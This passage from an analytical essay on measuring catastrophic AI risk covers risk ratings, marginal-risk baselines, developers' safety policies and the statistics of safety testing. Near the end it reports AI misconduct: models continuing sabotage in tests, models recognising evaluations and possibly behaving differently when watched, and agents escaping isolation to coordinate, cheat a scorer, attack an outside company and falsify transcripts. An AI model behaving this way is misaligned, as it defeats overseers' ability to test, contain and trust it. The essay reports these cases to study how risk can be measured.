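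This weakens the argument that capabilities are easier to measure than risk. The reviewers had extensive access to private data but were more confident about the risk than about the threshold meant to stand in for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence the company withheld from the public could support several interpretations. Anthropic had redacted most of what the reviewers found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers.

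Ordinary tests are also becoming less useful. Models already score too high on Anthropic's clearest research evaluations for those evaluations to register further improvement. A newer one, CoBench, tests whether models can diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff once had to solve. Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal use, scores 62.8%. That is a usable measurement, but the threshold of about 85% for a model that could replace Anthropic's research staff is the company's own judgement.

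Companies can also rewrite a threshold as a model approaches it. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give attackers significant help but do not meet the new definition. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model that seems harmless crosses it, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hasn't. He would allow changes but demand much better reasons for them.

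The new wording may well describe the danger better. If Anthropic had derived the old threshold from a stated risk tolerance, as Koessler and colleagues propose, outsiders could ask whether the new one keeps the risk within the same limit. Without a stated tolerance, they can only compare the wording of the two thresholds.

### What a verbal rating leaves out

A verbal rating has some advantages when the evidence is this poor. Anthropic's senior staff disagreed about the misalignment rating, and the company could raise it by one step without inventing a falsely precise figure such as 0.3%. A published figure might also have been harder to revise upwards.

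Nobody can compare a rating of "low" with a numeric tolerance, or add it to another developer's rating to find the total risk. Koessler and colleagues count "only proceed if risk is deemed low" as a possible risk threshold, but they find that regulators very rarely use purely verbal ones. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports outside audits of AI companies but thinks much of the talk about them is premature, because the companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute.

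The change in rating also had no predetermined consequence. When the change was published, Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. By late September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, but Cotra links this to the incidents themselves. If Anthropic had set a tolerance in advance, readers of the August report could have checked whether "low" was still within it.

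Anthropic could fix part of this by attaching a range to each word. Koessler and colleagues describe scales like this, with bands such as 1–5%. For example, "very low" could mean a chance of less than one in 100,000 a year, and "low" could mean between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. These bands are wide enough that people with different estimates could still choose the same one, and outsiders could compare the rating with a limit such as the British F-N line.

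Nobody can check such a rating against a record of catastrophes, but a company could also estimate the probability of more frequent events. For example, Anthropic could estimate the chance that it will discover another large group of users without safeguards in the next twelve months. After a few years, outsiders could compare these forecasts with what happened and get some idea of how far to trust the company's estimates of rarer events.

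## Judging a model by the risk it adds

A developer that can't estimate its model's total risk may still be able to say how much more dangerous the model makes the world. Marginal risk is that difference:

marginal risk = risk with the model released − risk in the baseline

The baseline is the world the developer uses for comparison. Absolute risk is the total risk, whatever its cause. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances for anyone to have good evidence about their absolute probability.

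The limit should be on the added probability, not the percentage increase. Koessler and colleagues point out that far more people would die if heart attacks became 5% deadlier than if shark attacks became 5% deadlier.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack is 20 in 10,000 once a new model is on sale. The table compares this with invented values for four baselines.

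| Baseline | Yearly chance in the baseline | Risk the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Today's tools, apart from a rival's newest model | 16 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Today's tools and the rival's newest model | 19 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A human expert who helps every attacker | 50 in 10,000 | −30 in 10,000 |

If the limit on added risk were 5 in 10,000, the model would fail when compared with a world without AI and pass when compared with the other three baselines. The expert baseline makes the model look beneficial because it assumes that every attacker has a virologist willing to help. Comparing a model with an expert is a reasonable way to test what it can do, but it leaves out how many more people can consult the model.

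Koessler and colleagues add that a company may or may not count its own existing models in the baseline. If it does, a dangerous model it released last year will make this year's model seem to add little risk.

Researchers choose different baselines too. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides a cyberattack into seven steps and examines what AI adds to traditional methods at each one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) compares open-weight models with the strongest closed models. It recommends the most intensive evaluation for a release that exceeds the closed models and only light measures for one well below them. But this compares the models' abilities rather than their risks. A closed model may have filters and staff who ban abusive accounts, so an open model with equal abilities could still add a lot of risk. A model well below the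 frontier of late 2026 may also be far stronger than anything on sale in 2023.

### GAMAB, the railway version

European transport regulation has a comparative rule called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". As Williams and colleagues explain, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The rule compares overall danger, so a new system can be worse in one respect if it makes up for it in another. Suppose that on an old railway line, collisions kill three people a decade and door accidents kill two. A replacement with one collision death and three door deaths a decade would pass, because the total would fall from five to four.

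A comparison like this can work even when the developer doesn't know how many people will be exposed. If a public chatbot gets one drug dose in 10,000 wrong and its successor gets one in 20,000 wrong, the successor halves the number of wrong answers, whether a thousand patients ask or ten million. This holds only if the same people use both models in the same way. If the successor attracts three times as many questions about doses, the number of wrong answers rises by half.

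*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing an AI system with the process it would replace when nobody can check either against the right answers. The outcomes may be years away, or people may have assumed for decades that the old process was safe. The method suits an organisation that is replacing a specific process. A general-purpose model often has no predecessor, because customers use it for things that nobody did before.

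A new signalling system normally replaces the old one, but a new AI model joins the models already on sale, so the total risk can grow even if each model is only as dangerous as the last. GAMAB also tends to make railways safer over time, because each generation must be at least as safe as the one before. AI models are becoming more capable, so the state of the art may become more dangerous every year. A rule that a new model be no more dangerous than existing ones would then become easier to meet.

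### Why count only the added risk

When a developer decides whether to release a model, any risk that would exist either way is not a result of that decision. For example, if a rival has already published weights that give criminals the same help, withholding the model would prevent few attacks, and honest users would lose its benefits.

A limit on absolute risk can even block a release that would make people safer. Suppose errors by an existing chatbot lead to 100 patient poisonings a year. If a new chatbot took half of its users and made a fifth as many errors per user, the total would fall to 60. The new chatbot's marginal risk is negative, but a ceiling of 50 poisonings for the whole market would block its release.

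Critics see marginal risk as an excuse. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* imagines a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. The analogy is good, but marginal reasoning would not excuse this laboratory. If nine others were just as careless and their accidents were independent, the tenth would still add 0.91 percentage points to the monthly risk. Other people's risks substantially reduce a developer's marginal risk only if they overlap with its own, as when an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, or if disaster is already likely. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third would add only 3.2 percentage points, because the first two would already have brought the total to 96%. A total that high seems a better reason to stop all three than to permit the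 third.

The law, too, sometimes holds a company liable for harm that would have happened without it. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner could truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be held responsible for the death.

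### Anthropic's change of commitment

Anthropic adopted a version of the marginal argument in February 2026. It had previously promised safeguards that would reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

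The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will, for instance, maintain its existing protections against the misuse of its models for biological weapons. But it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, and does not promise to do so alone.

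Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps this arrangement. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis there as the argument that its own risks are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the company finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on this argument to proceed, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much the comparison influenced its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

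Anthropic still assesses absolute risk, using ratings such as "low", but a high rating does not by itself oblige it to stop. It promises to delay a model only in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, so it could delay without losing its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. Otherwise, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

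The change was less abrupt than it looks. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, from October 2024, a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They describe the difference as one of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

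This change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen often. Under the new policy, that lack of information is a reason to stay with the weaker safeguards rather than to keep the stronger ones, as it was under the old policy.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They think admitting a constraint is better than keeping a promise the company would break, and point out that the escape clause rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its marginal risk was small. They remain concerned that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. This follows from Anthropic's own reasoning, because each company can call its rivals' risks unavoidable,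 but a regulator with authority over all of them would not have to treat any of those risks as unavoidable.

### OpenAI's clause on rival releases

Since April 2025, a clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to relax its requirements after a rival's unsafe release. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause does not define a meaningful increase numerically.

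In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

The condition about overall risk is harder to meet than it may seem. Suppose ten attackers a year approach OpenAI, whose safeguards stop 99% of them. A rival's safeguards stop 50%, and OpenAI considers lowering its own to 51%, which would still be more protective than the rival's. The table shows how many attackers would get help from either company, assuming that each attacker tries OpenAI first and makes one attempt per company, and that the companies' safeguards fail independently.

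| What the blocked attackers do | OpenAI stops 99% | OpenAI stops 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Try the rival, which stops 50% | 5.05 | 7.45 |
| Try the rival, which stops nobody | 10 | 10 |

Relaxing OpenAI's safeguards adds risk in every row except the last, where everyone OpenAI blocks goes to a rival with no safeguards. If the rival has even mediocre safeguards, relaxing OpenAI's gives attackers a second good chance to succeed.

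Williams and colleagues doubt that real attackers would behave as in the last row. An attacker may not know that the rival's model is more helpful, or may find it hard to run. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either is alone. OpenAI would also have to judge the rival model's abilities and safeguards from outside, which is hard because developers keep some details secret and have trouble assessing even their own models.

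For accidents, the argument is weaker still. People seeking medical advice don't look for the least careful chatbot, so every company that lowers its standards exposes more people to bad advice. The risks of losing control of different models may not overlap either. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second one like it could nearly double the total chance of an escape.

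By October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors, according to Williams and colleagues. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has killed more people. Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its "critical" level for a model without which a given catastrophe would not occur. Read literally, that definition means that once two companies offer equally dangerous models, neither model could be rated critical.

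### How small increases add up

The best-known objection to judging a model by the risk it adds is that every model can look safe compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Alaga and Chen develop this objection in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025). The problem arises with a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, whereas a pre-AI baseline is a world without them, such as one with only the technology of 2023. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies do not consistently say which baseline they use.

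Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 10 in 10,000, and a regulator approves any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk that exists when it is released. Suppose also that each developer uses the full allowance.

| Release | Chance before release, per 10,000 | Added by the model | Chance after release, per 10,000 | Multiple of the starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
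| 2nd | 11.0 | 1.1 | 12.1 | 1.2 |
| 5th | 14.6 | 1.5 | 16.1 | 1.6 |
| 10th | 23.6 | 2.4 | 25.9 | 2.6 |

All ten models pass, and the total reaches 2.6 times its starting level. After 30 releases, it would reach 17 times the starting level. The allowance grows with the total, so the tenth developer may add more than twice as much risk as the first. If a company outside the regulator's control doubled the total, every law-abiding company could add twice as much risk as before.

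Limiting each model to an added risk of 1 in 10,000, as Koessler and colleagues' advice about absolute increases implies, would prevent this compounding. After ten releases, the total risk would be twice its starting level instead of 2.6 times, but it would keep rising. Real risks may grow more slowly than in the example, because some models replace others and some help defenders. A regulator that looked only at the latest increase could not tell whether the total was growing more slowly.

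### Repairing the baseline

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. For example, a company could report that its model adds 1 in 10,000 to today's risk and brings the total to 10 in 10,000 above the risk in a world without AI. Any company can do this on its own, and readers could track the second figure across releases, but disclosure doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model.

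Another fix is to freeze the baseline at one date, so that later models can't make the comparison more lenient. Anthropic now does this for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, which a model crosses if it can substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic compares the model with what a team would need without it, for example if the team had only the best AI models of 2023.

In the example of the ten releases, a regulator with a frozen baseline could cap total risk at twice its starting level. The seventh release would bring the total to 1.95 times that starting level, and the eighth would take it over the cap. But a cap on the total gives up the main attraction of marginal risk, which is that developers answer only for what their own decisions change. The eighth developer would have to stop largely because of what the first seven had done.

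A frozen baseline also becomes harder to test against. To find out what people could do with the tools of 2023, researchers would need participants who had not learned from later models. They would also have to decide whether to count later improvements in defence, such as better screening of orders for dangerous DNA. Freezing the baseline also does not settle whether the risk in 2023 was acceptable.

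A regulator could combine a marginal test with an absolute ceiling. For example, it could require that a model add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and that the total stay below 20 in 10,000. This would catch both a single dangerous release and a long series of small increases. But it would require an estimate of the total risk, which marginal analysis was meant to avoid, and somebody would have to decide how much risk each developer could add before the total reached the ceiling.

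The ceiling would also need an exception for models that lower the total risk, like the careful chatbot that takes users from a worse one. Otherwise it would keep out safer competitors to the dangerous models already on sale. The exception would be easy to abuse, since almost any developer could claim that its customers would otherwise use something worse.

If the total still exceeded the ceiling, the regulator could order companies to withdraw the models they host, but it could not recall published weights. It might therefore have to shut down models with good safeguards to offset the risk from copies that have none.

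## Limits per use and what testing can show

A regulator could limit the probability of harm per use to try to avoid estimating a model's total risk. The limit could apply to each query, task or hour of operation, much as aviation's limit applies to each flight hour. The developer can start working towards the limit before it knows how many people will use the model, but nobody can tell whether the limit is strict enough without that number.

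### From one use to a billion a day

Suppose each use has the same probability p of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance that n uses all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When np is small, the chance of at least one harm in n uses is close to np. If p, the chance of harm per use, is one in a million, then 10,000 uses have a 0.995% chance of causing at least one harm, and np is 1%. The approximation becomes less accurate as np approaches 1, where the true chance is about 63%. The average number of harms is always np.

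Suppose people use a model a billion times a day. A limit of one harm per billion uses would then allow an average of one harm a day, or 365 a year. Society might tolerate 365 patients a year taking a wrong dose and recovering, but it would not tolerate 365 epidemics. To hold the chance of a catastrophe to 1 in 5,000 a year, the British anchor for accidents with 50 or more deaths, the developer must divide that figure by 365 billion uses. The result is about 5.5 in 10¹⁶, or one catastrophe in 1.8 quadrillion uses. If use grows tenfold, the limit per use must become ten times stricter to keep the annual risk the same.

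The figure also depends on what counts as one use. An AI agent may send 5,000 queries to a model to complete one task. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the task has about a 0.5% chance of causing harm. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made the same conversion for a flight computer that reads ten inputs a second. If the computer is allowed at most one failure per billion ten-hour flights, it can fail on at most 2.8 of every 10¹⁵ inputs. That limit is about five times more lenient than the catastrophe limit for the AI model, so engineers have faced limits about this small before.

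### What a clean run of tests proves

If testers run a model n times and see no failures, the true failure rate may still be above zero. This uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95% upper bound, the failure rate p at which n runs would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Harm at that rate, with a billion uses a day |
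|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million a day |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 a day |
| 5.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.5 in 10¹⁶ | 1 in 5,000 years |

Safety tests of AI models usually belong near the top of this table. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would continue attempts to sabotage research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. If Opus 4.7's result came from 1,000 trials, its true rate could still be 3 in 1,000.

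A large developer could run three billion trials, which equal three days of traffic in the example and would cost $30 million at an assumed one cent each. But someone also has to judge whether each answer was harmful, which would take people about 25,000 working years at one minute per answer. An automated grader is faster but makes mistakes, and if it misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. AISI built an automated monitor to catch models cheating on its tests and checked it against examples that staff had identified by hand, but still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

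Good models can also fail the test. A model whose true failure rate is exactly one in a billion has only a 5% chance of completing three billion trials without a failure, and one that is ten times safer still fails the test about one time in four. After a single failure, the testers need about 4.7 billion trials in all to reach the same bound. If the developer retrains the model to fix the problem, it can't simply carry over the earlier trials, because the retraining may have introduced a new fault.

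No one can show by testing that a model meets the limit in the bottom row of the table, because that would take 15,000 years of the model's full traffic without a catastrophe.

### What the builders of flight software found

Butler and Finelli reached a similar result for aircraft. A computer that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one such computer would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but budgets rarely allowed more than ten computers.

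They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from how quickly debugging improves a program. In one experiment, a program failed on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs after testers had removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program safe enough for flight. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs cause failures so rarely.

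Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argue that an observer who knows only that a program has run for a certain time without failing should give even odds that it will run for the same time again without failing. For an AI model used a billion times a day, a day without a failure would therefore justify only even odds of another day without one.

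To claim more than the test alone supports, an observer must have had good reason to trust the program beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini looked for such reasons and found them weak. For example, a company might point out that its methods have always produced safe systems. If all ten earlier systems were safe, and nothing else is known, the chance that the eleventh is unsafe is still 1 in 12. Even that calculation assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for AI models because developers build each one to do things the last one couldn't.

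Engineers outside software can make a part stronger than it needs to be and argue that ordinary loads won't break it. Littlewood and Strigini note that software usually has no equivalent of a load. It fails on particular combinations of inputs that may look no more demanding than the rest.

Measurement can still be useful for less extreme targets. Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli also accept that testing can work when a system rarely receives inputs and engineers can test it quickly.

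Suppose a group of hospitals consults a model 10,000 times a year about a rare disease and will accept one serious error a century. The limit is then one serious error per million uses, and three million trials without a serious error would support it. The hospitals can set and test this limit because they know how often they will use the model and what kind of question they will ask, which the developer of a general-purpose model does not know.

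### A certificate with a failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose making statistical testing a condition for selling AI systems. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer would then have to show by sampling that its system stays within the limit.

One example is a camera system that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian, with a limit borrowed from aviation of one failure in a billion hours. The tester starts with images that the system classifies correctly and adds random disturbances, such as glare or scratches on the lens. For each altered image, the tester records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. The tester then fits a bell curve to these scores to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, averages the estimates over many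 images, and adds a margin for sampling error.

The proposal has advantages over a rating such as "low". It separates the political choice of a limit from the measurement. Anybody can repeat the test without seeing inside the system, so a second team could show that a certificate was wrong.

But the method has not been shown to work at one in a billion. That failure rate lies about six standard deviations out on a bell curve, where a slight mismatch between the curve and the actual scores can change the estimate enormously. Levy and Perl report that the method came within 1% of the exact answer for small networks of about 300 neurons. For language models reading text with typing errors, it came within 0.17 percentage points, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times the proposed limit. With typing errors, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, in which case the formal guarantee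 doesn't apply.

The margin for sampling error is a further obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any failure rate and so doesn't give a smaller margin when failures are rare. A tester would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples to get the margin down to one in a billion with 99% confidence. If the tester instead counted failures and found none, 4.6 billion samples would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a billion.

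The limit is per hour, but the test measures failures per image. If the camera took ten pictures a second and an error on any one could cause a crash, the limit per image would have to be 36,000 times lower than the limit per hour.

Levy and Perl exclude attackers and inputs outside the agreed range, and they list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem. Their certificate could suit a braking system if the statistics were better. For a public chatbot, the authority would first have to specify the range of inputs, which amounts to listing the chatbot's uses, and nobody has such a list.

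### Weighting refusals by what people ask

Most safety benchmarks for language models don't try to estimate how often harm would occur in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% mainly or only report the share of answers that pass or fail, and that 81% cover only well-known risks. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinction.

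A refusal rate says little about risk unless one knows how often people make the request. Yu and colleagues therefore propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older, smaller model, using refusal rates from one benchmark and request shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column of the table adds the example of a billion uses a day.

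| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Calibrated frequency | Requests answered per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 5 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 11,000 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 14 in 10,000 | about 7 in 100,000 | about 69,000 |

The two refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points, but the model would answer about six times as many hateful requests as requests about self-harm. Yu and colleagues also give results for violence and sexual content, but these follow from the formula only if the shares printed for the two categories are swapped. The figures need correcting before anyone relies on them.

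The correction takes little effort and clearly improves on the raw refusal rate. But it gives a hazard rate, the frequency of bad answers, and a risk estimate must also account for their severity. One answer about self-harm may matter more than a thousand insults. The shares also describe only the people in WildChat. A model built into a school's homework tool or a game would receive different requests, and a model known for answering dangerous questions would attract more of them.

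The share of requests that involve the most harmful misuse is too small to measure. If a million recorded conversations contained no serious request for help with a biological weapon, the 3/n rule would still allow a rate of up to three in a million. At a billion uses a day, that could mean anywhere from zero to 3,000 such requests a day.

### Forecasting failures that the tests did not produce

Researchers have tried to get around the 3/n rule by extracting more information from each test. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that gets a refusal once may get a dangerous answer on the hundredth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates each prompt's probability of producing a dangerous answer, rather than recording one refusal. A probability of one in 1,000 is then a warning, even if the tester never sees the prompt produce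 such an answer.

Most of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, and a larger deployment will include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities of a harmful response grow in a regular way with the number of prompts. After a suitable logarithmic transformation, the ten worst prompts in a test lie roughly on a straight line. Extending that line forecasts how bad the worst prompt would be among, say, 100 times as many.

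They checked this by generating up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, then comparing forecasts from a small sample with results from the rest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their misuse settings, 72% of the forecasts of the worst prompt were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

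This is impressive for such small samples, but a factor of 50 matters when a regulator is checking a fixed limit. A forecast of one in a billion would be compatible with a true value of one in 20 million. The forecasts also extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses would require six, and Jones and colleagues saw the bias grow in one of their applications as they extrapolated further. They think larger extrapolations should work but lacked the resources to check.

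Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the probabilities of even rarer events, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They break a rare event into a series of more common ones. For a one-in-a-billion event, for instance, a program can look for internal states of the model that come partway towards it, then search among those for states that come closer, and so on. Nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, give a probability of one in a billion.

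Their experiments tested estimates of how likely very small language models, with up to four layers, were to choose a particular next word. Even in this simple setting, the methods gave different estimates. Earlier methods that search through possible inputs often found no failures and returned an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for safety. Another method tended to overestimate rare events, and the new one was usually less biased. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor worried about catastrophes may prefer the method that overestimates. That seems right, as long as the auditor doesn't present the result as a best estimate.

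### When real use differs from the test

Everything so far assumes that the test prompts are a fair sample of real ones. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that testing it in one environment could not predict how it would do in another. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source.

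A small change in the mix of uses can greatly change how often a model causes harm. Suppose a model answers one in 1,000 questions about a certain drug interaction dangerously and makes no other harmful mistakes. If one use in a million involves that interaction, the model causes one harm per billion uses. If a pharmacy chain then builds the model into its app and the share of uses involving the interaction rises to one in 10,000, the same model causes one harm per ten million uses, or 100 a day at a billion uses a day. If the testers had left out questions about that interaction, they could have run three billion trials, or even three trillion, without seeing a failure.

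Whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend on the wording as well as the subject. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the form of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. A benchmark with only one version of each request would not detect these switches.

Attackers make the problem worse because they choose their prompts and can repeat them. Suppose a prompt has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing instructions for a weapon. An attacker who submits it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting them at least once, and at a cent per attempt this would cost $300. An attacker who had downloaded the weights could do this unnoticed. For misuse, it would make more sense to limit a determined attacker's chance of success within a given budget than the chance of success per query. A regulator would then need to know how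 many such attackers there are, but not how many harmless requests the model handles.

### When copies fail together

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ also assumes that one failure does not make another more likely. Suppose a million copies of a model are running, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day. If the copies fail independently, about one fails each day, and more than ten almost never do. If they all share a flaw that appears on one day in a million, all of them fail on the same day about once every 2,700 years. Both cases average one failure a day and so meet the same per-use limit, but only the second could produce a catastrophe on a societal scale.

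Copies of a model share its flaws because they have the same weights, and they may also influence each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how this happened at OpenAI in July, during a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, based on several models, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, some noticed that a shared system for installing software revealed traces of other agents, and one of them used it to set up a message board.

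More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part. They sent over 70,000 messages and files in five days, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR, they were mostly trying to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group.

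Multiplying up the results of single-agent tests could not have predicted this. If one agent in 1,000 were willing to attack an outside company on its own, 1,200 independent agents would include about one attacker, and the chance of 700 attackers would be effectively zero. The agents also shared their discoveries on the board. Within hours of setting it up, they had worked out how to generate the secret code that proved success on any of their tasks, and the trick was available to all of them. They had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, which makes it harder to count failures from the records.

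Shared weaknesses also make layered safeguards less effective than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Suppose a model trained to refuse dangerous requests answers one in 1,000 of them, and a separate filter also misses one in 1,000. Only one dangerous request in a million gets past both if they fail independently, but as many as one in 1,000 could if the same wording fools both.

When separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. This limits the reliability gained by letting the versions vote, a method aviation engineers once hoped would produce very reliable software. In an experiment recounted by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that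 some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. A developer can measure this overlap for common failures, but for very rare ones the overlap is as hard to measure as the failures themselves.

### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a braking system, an AI model may behave differently when it is being watched. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model that recognises an evaluation may appear harmless during it and act differently after release. More capable models will probably also be better at hiding that they have recognised an evaluation.

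AISI already lists models' growing awareness of being tested as a reason for caution about its sabotage results. Suppose that in 96% of trials, a model considered that it might be in a test.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and even if it does, it may still behave normally. But in the worst case, only the 4% of trials in which the model didn't consider this possibility are evidence of how it acts when it thinks nobody is testing it. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate in that situation would then be 75/n instead of 3/n, and a developer would need 75 billion trials without a failure to support a limit of one in a billion. Even that is optimistic, because the 4% may be unusual cases. If the model recognised every trial as a test, more trials of the same kind would not help.

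Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on recorded conversations, and those who host their models can also watch real use. A developer whose chatbot is used a billion times a day could learn within days how often it gives a wrong dose, if the developer can recognise the error in its records. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches as complex systems whose very high reliability became known in this way, through the operation of many copies. The method works only for failures that society can survive while they are counted. It can support a per-use limit on wrong doses but not one on epidemics, because the first epidemic would be too late to discover that the limit was wrong.

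## One yearly budget for all uses

A regulator that wants to limit epidemics can instead start with the total risk it will accept from AI in a year, whatever people use the models for, and divide it among hazards, models and developers. It doesn't need to know in advance how many queries people will send, but it must decide how large each share should be.

### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

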